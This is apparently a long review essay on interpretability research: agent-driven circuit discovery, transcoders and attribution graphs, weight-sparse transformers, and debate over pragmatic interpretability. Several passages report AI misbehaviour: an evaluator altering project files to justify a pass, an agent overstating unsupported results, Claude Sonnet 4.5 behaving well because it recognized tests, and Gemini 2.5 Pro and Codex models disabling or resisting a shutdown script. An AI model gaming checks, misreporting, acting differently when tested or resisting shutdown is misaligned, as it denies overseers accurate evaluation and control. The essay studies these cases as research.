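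Testing hypotheses was harder for the agents than forming them. In a sample of 17 components, the three stronger models nearly always based their hypotheses on what they had observed. But their planned tests were often incomplete, and GPT-5.4, which planned the best tests, often wrote code that didn't run.

An agent can give the known answer without doing the research. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HYVE's fixed procedure. It identified the task as often as HYVE did with the same language model, but intervened on the model under study in only 15 cases. It relied on observation alone in another 12, and guessed from the examples without loading the model in the remaining four.

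Results on these small models may not carry over to larger ones. Khan and colleagues tried three of the agents on a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B. The original study of this circuit appeared after the language models' reported training cutoffs. Claude described eight components correctly and two partly correctly, while GPT-5.4 described six correctly and three partly correctly. Gemini, which had been best at identifying tasks on the small models, got only one fully right and seven wrong. It often assumed that a component mattered because its output was related to the answer, even when interventions showed little effect. The researchers had to establish each component's role by hand to mark these answers, so this test of automated explanation also depended on a small case study.

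### Rerunning the research

Another way to check an explanation is to rerun the experiments behind it. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI evaluator that reads a project's report, runs its code and tries to reproduce its results. It also checks whether the conclusions follow from the evidence and whether the findings apply to new data or models.

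They tested the evaluator on 30 interpretability projects, 20 produced by AI agents and ten by human researchers. Half of the agents' projects replicated known results, such as the IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits, and the other half explored open questions, such as how a model detects sarcasm. The evaluator assessed each project three times, and a checklist item counted as passed only if the project passed it every time.

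| Projects | Average share of checks passed | Share that reported statistical uncertainty adequately |
|---|---|---|
| Agents replicating known results | 75.0% | 0% |
| Agents exploring open questions | 75.7% | 0% |
| Human researchers | 78.9% | 60% |

More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but this doesn't mean that 90% of the findings were false. The checks included whether every block of code ran without error and whether any code was redundant, and agents often made an early mistake and fixed it in the next block.

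Anyone who ran the code could detect some serious failures without knowing the right circuit. In the IOI replication, the agent reported that its circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis, but the circuit's logit difference was −4.2% of the full model's, so on average it slightly preferred the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was repeating what it remembered from the literature. In a project on unanswerable questions, removing the supposed circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components.

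One human project lacked the code for some of its published experiments, and another included a notebook file that wouldn't open. All the failures to generalize were in human projects, partly because their code was often written for a particular model. None of the ten projects was a classic circuit study, so the results are only weak evidence about whether those would pass.

The evaluator found 67 of the 87 problems that human judges identified, and 51 that they had missed. It was also faster than the judges, who spent an average of 2.2 hours per project. But the three judges were authors of the study, and each project had only one judge. In early runs, the evaluator sometimes changed a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. The 20 problems it missed included an effect claimed across several tasks that came from only one of them.

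### What a published circuit can settle

A published circuit is most useful for catching clear failures. Several studies have confirmed that Name Mover 9.9 copies names in GPT-2 small, so a method that can't find it has missed something important or is designed to find something else. Khadka's search program ranked another Name Mover, 9.6, near the bottom because backup heads hid the effect of removing it. This error was easy to recognize because the circuit was already known.

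Extra components are much weaker evidence against a method. If an algorithm selects a head that Wang and colleagues left out, researchers should test that head before lowering the algorithm's score. For the same reason, small differences in overlap with a published circuit can't show which of two good algorithms is better. A compiled model suits that comparison better because its circuit is known, but researchers also need to check that the ranking holds in ordinary models. In tests by Shi and colleagues, circuits built into a model met the criteria for an ideal circuit, while circuits found in trained models met them to varying degrees.

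A famous circuit loses much of its value as a test for AI agents once the models have learned about it. New case studies could replace it, which is a practical reason to keep producing some. But they would have to be more reliable than the IOI circuit, with evidence for each component's role and a record of which parts remain uncertain. Researchers would also need to test agents on them before the answers entered the training data.

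## Do sparse replacement models make head-level case studies obsolete?

Most published circuits are lists of attention heads and whole MLPs, and these may be the wrong parts to study. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) argues that components this large do many unrelated jobs across ordinary text. We therefore learn little about what a component contributes from knowing that it matters for a task. The problem is worst for MLPs, which the IOI study left in place and never explained.

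Splitting an MLP into its neurons helps only partly, because superposition spreads each concept over many neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an interpretable feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so a circuit that includes them all is too big to understand.

Researchers have tried two ways around this. One is to imitate an existing model's MLPs with a sparse replacement model, whose parts are easier to interpret. The other is to train a new model with fewer connections.

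### How a transcoder imitates an MLP

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the same activation it receives. It can describe what is in the residual stream before and after an MLP, but not how the MLP gets from one to the other. A transcoder instead takes the MLP's input and predicts its output:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the MLP's input, ŷ is the predicted output, and z lists how active each feature is. The function f sets low values to zero, so most features are inactive at any one time. Each feature reads one direction in the input and, when active, writes one vector to the output. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to bring ŷ close to the MLP's real output while keeping few features active. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) report in *circuit-tracer* that there are often at least 32 times as many features as entries in the input vector.

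In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Ameisen and colleagues write the predicted output at layer ℓ as

ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ) a(1) + W(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

where a(k) lists the feature activations at layer k, and W(k→ℓ) contains the vectors that those features write to layer ℓ.

Cross-layer transcoders shorten explanations, because models often strengthen the same concept over several layers. On a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country, ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer. But the ordinary transcoders had also shown Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the shorter version omits. If the model does rely on that reinforcement, the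 shorter explanation is wrong about how the model reaches its answer.

### How to build an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced all the MLPs in the research model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. They excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or that were very easy for it.

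A stand-in that gives a different answer half the time is not good enough for explaining a particular answer. For each prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model, which corrects the transcoder's mistakes:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and store its attention patterns, the scaling factors that it applies to the residual stream, and the output of every MLP.
2. Replace the MLPs with transcoder features, but keep the stored attention patterns and scaling factors fixed.
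3. At each layer and token position, add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction.

The error terms guarantee that the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model, so this match isn't evidence that the explanation is right.

An attribution graph shows how the answer arises in this local model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. The strength of the edge from a source s to a target t is

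A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection on this prompt. If a feature has an activation of 4 and the weight is 0.5, it adds 2 to the target's input. Adding up all the incoming edges, along with any constant, gives the target's total input, which determines whether it is active. With the attention patterns fixed, these direct effects are exact, whereas attribution patching can only estimate the effect of a change. But they are exact for the local replacement model, which may not work in the same way as the original.

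The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. An algorithm removes the nodes and edges with the least influence on the answer, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the share of behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers then read text examples that activate each feature, label the features, and group those that seem to have the same role.

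### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found signs that the model first works out that Dallas is in Texas, and also signs that it has memorized the answer.

One path in the graph runs from Dallas features to Texas features, then to features that raise the score for "Austin". In a second path, the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital, which also raise the score for "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to the answer, skipping the Texas step.

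The researchers tested this by changing groups of features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those that favour naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that favour naming a capital produced answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

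That substitution is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because it changes the original model's answer in a specific way that the graph predicts. Some other measurements are weaker evidence. In these experiments, Lindsey and colleagues hold a group of features at the changed values up to a chosen layer, so the effects on other features before that layer must match the direct effects in the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

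A head-level study could have found heads that carry information from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but a list of heads wouldn't show that the information included "Texas". Attribution graphs are clearly better for this kind of question.

Lindsey and colleagues report that when the graphs work, an experienced reader can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, although testing it can take longer. But they roughly estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even they cover only a small part of what the model does.

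### Greater-than, by hand and with transcoders

The greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small completes a range of years, allows a direct comparison because Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already explained it by hand. They also examined individual neurons in the MLPs that compare the years. Together, these neurons lower the scores of years before the start year and raise the scores of later years, and the pattern shifts with the start year.

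The interpretability company Goodfire repeated the analysis with a cross-layer transcoder. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the researchers gave GPT-2 small a transcoder with 589,824 features and built a graph for one prompt, about a war that began in 1711. For each of the ten most likely answers, they took the 16 features with the strongest connections to it. They then measured which end years each feature promoted for about 100 different start years, and chose the clearest or most interesting features by hand. These are five of them:

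| Start years that activate the feature | End years it promotes |
|---|---|
| No clear pattern | Mainly those after 60 |
| 06 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| 11 only | Around 11 |
| Below 27 | Low numbers |
| Odd numbers | Even numbers |

The transcoder revealed number features relevant to the task without the long series of interventions in the original study. It also revealed features that the hand-built study hadn't reported. The feature in the last row, for example, is also active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, as in "pros and cons". Goodfire suggests that it represents opposition in general, including the contrast between odd and even. Another feature promotes multiples of five.

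But the comparison itself was less clear than in the hand-built study. The first feature in the table promotes 62 even when the start year is 90, although the end year should be later than the start year. The third looks like a memorized entry for a single year. The fourth promotes small numbers. That seems wrong for this task, but it might help if other features rule out the years before 1711, since few wars last for decades.

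There are at least two possible reasons for the difference. GPT-2 small may use many narrow rules that look like one broad comparison when neurons combine them. Or the transcoder may have split a broad comparison into narrow pieces because it has to keep the number of active features small. Some of the odd features may also be specific to 1711, since Goodfire selected the features using a single prompt, while Hanna, Liu and Variengien combined results from many. Testing these explanations would require suppressing the features in GPT-2 small and checking whether its predictions change as expected. Goodfire measured each feature's direct contribution to the answer, but not the effect of removing it.

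Replacement models compare more favourably on addition. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found rules of thumb like those that Nikankin and colleagues had found in neurons, and their graph for 36 + 59 also showed how the rules connect. One path computes the final digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9, while another estimates the size of the sum, and together they give 95.

The graph included an intermediate step that the earlier account lacked, and there is a mathematical reason to expect one. Before the threshold, a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. If I(x, y) is its input for x + y, then

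I(1, 4) + I(2, 3) = I(1, 3) + I(2, 4)

If a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive, so the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. No single feature can therefore compute "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. The model needs intermediate features, such as ones for particular pairs of digits, which the researchers found.

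The explanation predicted the results of some interventions better than others. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added two numbers ending in 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

### Why does the model look there?

Attribution graphs take the attention patterns from the original model and don't explain them. For many behaviours, the main thing a researcher wants to know is why the heads attend where they do.

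Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier, but not how an induction head found the name. Earlier work on heads could explain that, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method could be seen as a step backwards here.

The same would probably happen with IOI. A graph could trace the answer back to "Mary", but it wouldn't explain why the Name Movers attend to Mary rather than John, which is the main thing the IOI study explained. Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. When Haiku correctly chose option B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph led back to the label "B" without showing how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

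The researchers also kept attention patterns fixed in their follow-up interventions, so those experiments can't show whether changing a feature would change where the model attends.

### Errors and missing features

Error terms are a second gap, because nobody can interpret them or trace them back further. In the largest transcoder for Haiku, the normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the smaller research model. For example, when Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers could see features related to refusal but not what had activated them.

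Graphs can also miss causes that involve a feature being inactive, because they normally include only active features. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher needs to know why the inability features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about real and invented people, much as earlier researchers had compared sentences with and without a repeated name.

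A replacement model with a small error can still work differently from the original. To check, the researchers made matching changes to both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the differences grew with each layer. Short connections in a graph are therefore more trustworthy than long chains.

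Research published in 2026 has reduced the computation the method needs and applied it to more models, but it has done less to test the explanations. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, produced cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 and for a Llama model with a billion parameters. Training one for Llama took 17 hours on eight high-end graphics processors. The graphs had a replacement score of about 0.8, meaning that roughly 80% of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the prompt rather than to error terms. The score is a useful measure of how much the graphs leave out, but a graph with a high score could still describe the wrong mechanism.

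*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that replacing only the late layers of image models kept performance close to the original's, but replacing all layers for all parts of the image lowered it. Cross-layer transcoders did about as well as ordinary transcoders, so their main advantage was showing connections between layers.

### One feature or twelve?

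Features are often too narrow to describe a task as a whole, though researchers hoped they would be stable enough to do this and specific enough to separate tasks. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature was active on only some. Larger transcoders had narrower features.

Li and Subramani found a similar problem when they repeated their comparison of circuits in Gemma-2-2B using sparse autoencoder features. The feature circuits were about as specific to their task as the neuron circuits, with an average gap of 28.3% of the model's original accuracy compared with 29.7% for neurons, and were only slightly more consistent from prompt to prompt.

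This is a preliminary result from one model, and the features came from sparse autoencoders, so cross-layer transcoders might do better. The analysis also counts two features as different even if they mean nearly the same thing, so grouping them might reveal a stable circuit. Still, the result means that switching to features doesn't automatically solve the problem of describing a whole task. A graph explains one prompt, and someone has to work out which parts of the explanation apply to other prompts.

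In principle, the fixed weights between features could provide a single explanation for all prompts. Ameisen and colleagues found these weights hard to interpret, partly because two features can be strongly connected even if they are never active together. The weights were clearer for addition, where the researchers could restrict the analysis to features active on sums.

### Training a model with few connections

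All these difficulties come from interpreting a replacement model instead of the original. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) avoided this by training models in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. The models resemble GPT-2 but were trained only on Python code. After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

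They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm looked for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed level of accuracy. The parts of these circuits are much smaller than heads, and include single neurons and single channels (the individual numbers that a head reads and writes). On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

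The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the text, where it determines the answer. This explains both why the head attends where it does and what it copies. Kamath and colleagues have extended attribution graphs to attention by tracing attention to pairs of features, but Gao and colleagues note that the results are usually still complicated because the computation is spread over many heads.

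A second circuit determines whether the model closes one list or two nested ones. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and the model closes two lists if the average is high enough. In a long nested list, the average may be too low, since two open brackets among ten tokens give 0.2 but two among a hundred give only 0.02. As predicted, the model failed to close very long nested lists correctly. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite mistake. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on the long lists, so the circuit helped to predict a failure in models other than the one studied.

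### How does this compare with IOI?

These circuits are far simpler than the one for IOI. The IOI circuit's 26 heads each have 64 channels for the information they copy, or 1,664 in total. The quotation-mark circuit needs one channel for finding the mark, one for copying its type and two MLP neurons. The test was also somewhat stricter, because Gao and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over the general training data, whereas Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences closely resembling the IOI prompts.

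But Wang and colleagues explained an existing model, while Gao and colleagues trained new ones to be easier to explain. A small circuit in a sparse model doesn't show that GPT-2 has an equally small one that researchers missed. The tasks also differ, and choosing between two kinds of quotation mark may be easier than finding the unrepeated name. Adhikari's two-head model raised a similar problem, although the sparse models are more realistic because they learned to predict code in general rather than to do a single task.

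The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits simpler but predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect to train a state-of-the-art model this way. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) adds that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained.

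One possible solution is to connect a sparse model to an existing one. Gao and colleagues trained the two with "bridges", which translate activations between them at every layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, translated the change and applied it to the existing model, which became much more likely to use the other kind of mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on when a line of code should end in a colon. These results are encouraging, but two signals in a four-layer model are not enough to show that the method can explain a large one.

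*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the weights remaining in the sparse models have an understandable role even on their own, which isn't true of ordinary models.

### Who writes the explanation?

Both approaches automate more of the search than the IOI team could, but people still do much of the explaining. Gao and colleagues wrote their 20 tasks by hand and interpreted the circuits for three of them, chosen because they looked simple. Each circuit took about a day of a researcher's time, which included removing unnecessary nodes the algorithm had left in and checking each description with activation patching. They could only partly explain the third circuit, which tracks the type of a variable.

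For attribution graphs, the manual work starts after the software has produced the graph. Ameisen and colleagues generally trusted human labels for features more than automated ones, and they found no automatic method of grouping features that was good enough for all their explanations. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) relied on human experts to turn each graph into a final circuit. Anthropic released its software along with graphs it hadn't yet analysed, and invited other people to look for circuits in them.

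Feature labels are a likely source of mistakes. Labels for addition features are unusually easy to check, because researchers can test a feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found that they had mislabelled many features by relying on examples from ordinary text. For instance, they had labelled a feature for adding 6 and 9 as a feature for any sum ending in 5. There is no such complete test for features related to refusal or deception.

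The three kinds of study divide the work differently:

| | IOI study | Attribution graph | Weight-sparse circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model explained | Existing | Existing, by way of a stand-in | New and small |
| Parts | Whole heads | Features that replace MLPs | Single neurons and channels |
| Covers | One task | One prompt | One task |
| Attention patterns | Partly explained | Taken as given | Partly explained |
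| MLPs | Left in place | Mostly explained by features | Included in the circuit |

Researchers can now start from one prompt, without hundreds of matching sentences or a guess about the mechanism, so they can study behaviours that would never fit a template. This removes one of the main reasons for studying artificial tasks. But to claim that the mechanism is general, they still have to choose other prompts and test it on them.

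Sparse replacement models have changed the units that case studies analyze more than they have replaced case studies. Lindsey and colleagues present a series of case studies, each of which explains a chosen behaviour and tests the explanation with interventions. For behaviours that depend mainly on MLPs, such as recalling facts or doing arithmetic, a new study that lists heads and leaves every MLP intact would now be hard to justify. The older methods are still useful for explaining why a model attends to one word rather than another, which a standard attribution graph leaves out. A researcher could start with a graph to see what information matters, then use path patching to find out which heads move it and what determines where those heads attend.

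## Should case studies be judged by their use on practical tasks?

Finding a circuit can take months, and even a correct one may not be worth that time. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in December 2025, made roughly this argument about much of the field's work. The team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now chose problems by how much they mattered for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people. It urged other researchers to do the same. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, knew the older kind of work well because he had supervised the copy suppression study.

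### Measuring progress on proxy tasks

The team worries most that researchers easily fool themselves with ideas that are satisfying but false, or true but unimportant. It therefore starts from a goal that would matter for safety, which it calls a North Star. Such goals usually concern future models, so researchers can't test them directly yet. Instead, they choose a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that should track progress towards the goal. A proxy is good if success on it would make them more confident of reaching the goal.

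The team's leading example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intend, had fallen to 0%. But Sonnet had become much better at recognizing tests, and was behaving well in order to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic recorded the model's activations on a prompt about being tested and on one about talking to a real user, and took the difference:

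v = a(test) − a(real user)

Researchers call v a steering vector. When Lindsey's team subtracted it from Sonnet's activations as the model ran, Sonnet was less inclined to treat the situation as a test, and the rate rose to about 8%. The North Star is to stop future models from acting differently when they are tested, and the proxy task is to suppress Sonnet's awareness of being tested.

Lindsey's team had only a rough idea of what was happening inside Sonnet, but the method still worked. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than a vector made from a single pair of prompts. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the post appeared, said the field's pursuit of near-complete understanding had been useless for this problem. The post acknowledges that the vector might contain concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would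 have caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. The DeepMind team doubts this but thinks researchers have to check.

### Lessons from sparse autoencoders

In early 2024, the DeepMind team was trying to make sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately while keeping few features active. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a smaller error was useful for, so the team learned to distrust its own measures of progress.

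The team learned more when it tried to use the autoencoders. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary one, but this was mostly wrong. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler methods such as steering vectors worked better. But autoencoders were good at revealing things that nobody was looking for, such as features that track whether the model has any information about a person or place. The team concluded that the method was useful but didn't justify the effort the field was putting into it. It doubts it could have learned this from reconstruction scores alone.

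A circuit's faithfulness score has the same limitation. If the score improves from 87% to 95%, we can't tell from that alone what we can now do with the circuit.

### Simple methods first

The team also advises researchers to try the simplest methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it learned that it would shut down before finishing them all. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and found that it seemed confused about which instruction came first, although its behaviour looked like self-preservation. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied.

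They never had to look inside the model. The explanation doesn't cover every model, though, because another group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even after this clarification. The DeepMind team concludes from such cases that studying a model's internals isn't inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour. Either can mislead, and researchers have to try to prove themselves wrong whichever they use.

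### What about GPT-2 small?

For researchers who want to explore without a fixed task, Google DeepMind recommends settings that resemble important aspects of future systems, such as the reasoning of current models or real cases of deception. It explicitly leaves out GPT-2 small, toy models, and models deliberately trained to misbehave, because it considers them so artificial that a project can easily end up describing quirks that don't generalize. It doesn't rule out such projects, but expects them to have an especially convincing goal and proxy task.

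Work on GPT-2 small has a somewhat better record than this suggests, because several types of head first described there also turned up in other models, even though the individual heads and connections did not carry over. One of the team's reasons for changing course also goes back to this model. The team lists self-repair as an obstacle to full reverse-engineering because it prevents researchers from drawing clean conclusions from interventions, and the first known example of self-repair came from the IOI study. A case study of a small model thus gave a leading laboratory one of its reasons for choosing different research, a use that nobody could have specified as the study's proxy task in 2022.

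The argument for exploring GPT-2 small is weaker now. The team notes that neglected settings have more left to discover, and interpretability researchers have studied few language models as much as this one.

### What the team concedes

The team doesn't require every project to fix a safety problem. If the aim is to understand something, a correct, falsifiable prediction counts as a proxy task. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests. The prediction should be about more than interpretability concepts. Showing that a vector makes a model more likely to blackmail is better evidence than showing that a feature is "causally meaningful" and has a plausible label.

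This standard requires that understanding the phenomenon itself serve the larger goal. The team thinks insights into models very different from future ones rarely do so. Projects on such models mostly contribute evidence about which methods work, so researchers should compare their methods with simpler ones.

The team also agrees that some of the field should pursue basic science, though its members disagree about how much. It accepts that undirected research may produce more of the biggest discoveries. Its recommendation is for what an additional researcher should do. The team expects the field to do too much curiosity-driven work because many researchers find it the most appealing.

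### Does the IOI study pass?

Wang and colleagues wrote their trick sentences, which repeat both names, partly as a way of evaluating what they had learned from the circuit. The table compares them with ordinary sentences and with the control, which mentions John again instead of Mary:

| Sentences | Average logit difference | Probability of "Mary" | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI sentences | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
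| John mentioned again | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Mary mentioned again | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

This meets the DeepMind team's standard for a falsifiable prediction because it concerns the model's answers and could have been wrong. But it is a weak test of the circuit. As Wang and colleagues concede, people could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit, for example by guessing that GPT-2 prefers whichever name has occurred less often. The result supports the claim that the model detects repetition, but hardly tests the proposed roles of the circuit's 26 heads.

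A better test of usefulness would give two groups of people the model and the same amount of time to find its failures, but give only one group the circuit. The circuit would be useful if that group found more failures, or kinds that the other group missed. Wang and colleagues made no such comparison. The published algorithm might also mislead people, since it has no step that uses the object being given, and Zhang and colleagues later found that some of GPT-2's mistakes depend on which object it is.

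### Is it true, and is it worth the time?

In his talk, Nanda separates whether a finding is true from whether it is useful. An objective test helps to show that a finding is true, but to show that it is useful, researchers also need a reason to think the test is related to something that matters. The IOI prompts provide some evidence that a finding is true but almost none that it is useful, because making GPT-2 small confuse two names isn't a step towards any obvious safety goal.

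Whether a circuit correctly explains a behaviour and whether the study was worth doing are questions that need different evidence. A circuit that fails on new prompts is a poor explanation, however important the behaviour is. Even when a circuit passes every test, the year spent finding it may have been badly used if researchers could have learned as much from a shorter study. Other researchers found the concepts from the IOI study useful, so showing that its circuit is incomplete doesn't show that the study was a waste of time. But the usefulness of those concepts isn't evidence that the circuit is right.

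An earlier debate, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, shows how hard it is to decide how much understanding is enough. One sceptic shared Chan's worry about high percentages, and estimated that an explanation covering less than about 98% of GPT-4's performance might only describe what GPT-3.5 could already do. A defender replied that the differences relevant to safety probably come from a few places where GPT-4 succeeds and GPT-3.5 fails, rather than from a small improvement everywhere. If so, explaining those places could matter more than explaining a high percentage of overall performance.

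The participants also came up with a much more demanding test for case studies. Researchers would take an explanation of how a large model does a task, add it to a small model that does the task badly, and see whether the small model gets 80% of the way to the large one's performance. Passing would be strong evidence that the explanation had captured an ability the small model lacked.

The sceptics in that debate were willing to support a promising young method that still lost to its rivals, as long as researchers eventually compared it with them. They thought researchers could justify a programme with improvement on some task over time or a clear argument for why it would become useful, and they worried about work with neither.

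### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI, lead author of the study of weight-sparse models, defended the more ambitious goal in the same week as the DeepMind post. He compares most current methods to debugging a program by adding print statements. Each statement reveals a little, but the programmer can still misunderstand the program for a long time. A debugger shows the program's state directly and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects understanding a model's internals to help most when its behaviour fits several explanations, such as when researchers suspect that a model is scheming, or secretly working against its developers.

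His second argument is that AGI will probably look very different from current models. If nobody knows why a safety method works, nobody can predict when it will stop working. Researchers who understand the mechanism have a better chance of predicting which changes will break the method, or at least of noticing in time. This is a weakness of the Sonnet result, because success on one model doesn't show whether a similar steering vector would work on a model that represents tests differently.

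Gao also denies that ambitious research lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with values predicted from its written explanation, or apply causal scrubbing to a circuit, and measure how much the model's performance drops. He says every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions and have plenty of room for progress. He admits that researchers have little incentive to meet a stricter test, because the result may look no more impressive than earlier circuits. He proposes that the field value rigour more.

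Gao and the DeepMind team disagree most clearly on this question. Gao regards better scores on strict tests as progress in themselves. The DeepMind team wants to judge reverse-engineering by how much it helps with practical tasks, and its experience with autoencoders is a good reason for caution. A perfect score on Gao's tests would mean a great deal, but a partial score leaves the familiar problem of not knowing what the missing part contains.

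Gao's argument also gives limited support to the older kind of case study. He describes the IOI circuit as a very complex explanation of a simple behaviour, with no attempt to explain the MLPs, and he prefers the smaller circuits in weight-sparse models. OpenAI calls even the weight-sparse approach "a very ambitious bet" and expects a long path from it to understanding the most powerful models.

A commenter replying to Gao's defence asked what full understanding could mean. No person could hold all the details of a large model in their head, so the goal might instead be to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. But a certain answer would still require accounting for all the details, to show that nothing elsewhere in the model undermines it. That leaves the more modest goal of finding answers that are more reliable than other methods provide, though not certain.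 The commenter had become less hopeful about this too, partly because of self-repair and negative heads, and wondered how it differed from the pragmatic goal. They still liked most of the research Gao was defending, and thought much of it more likely than other work to remain relevant to very different AI systems. They objected mainly to promising something that may be impossible.

### Can researchers plan for breakthroughs?

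In a comment under the Google DeepMind post, Richard Ngo, who works on theories of agency, objected to choosing research by its expected impact because he thought it steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. He gave the example of Newton and Darwin, who couldn't have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had developed the theories. In his view, requiring results within ten years, as the DeepMind team roughly does, would have made things worse.

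Newton and Darwin show that great discoveries can come without a plan, but they don't show how often curiosity leads nowhere, because most researchers who followed an interesting question for years and found little have been forgotten. The DeepMind team sees the problem as deciding which ideas deserve persistence. It suggests that researchers stop after about two weeks to check whether an exploration is getting anywhere, and they may continue if they see signs of progress. Two weeks is short for a hand-built circuit study, although it might be enough to find the first few important attention heads.

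Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's AGI safety team, replied that most progress comes from small improvements and that such work can substantially reduce the risks from AI. Ngo clarified that he wasn't mainly criticizing pragmatic interpretability and wanted more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. He considered mechanistic interpretability one of only two areas of AI safety that seemed reliably beneficial. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that now worries safety researchers.

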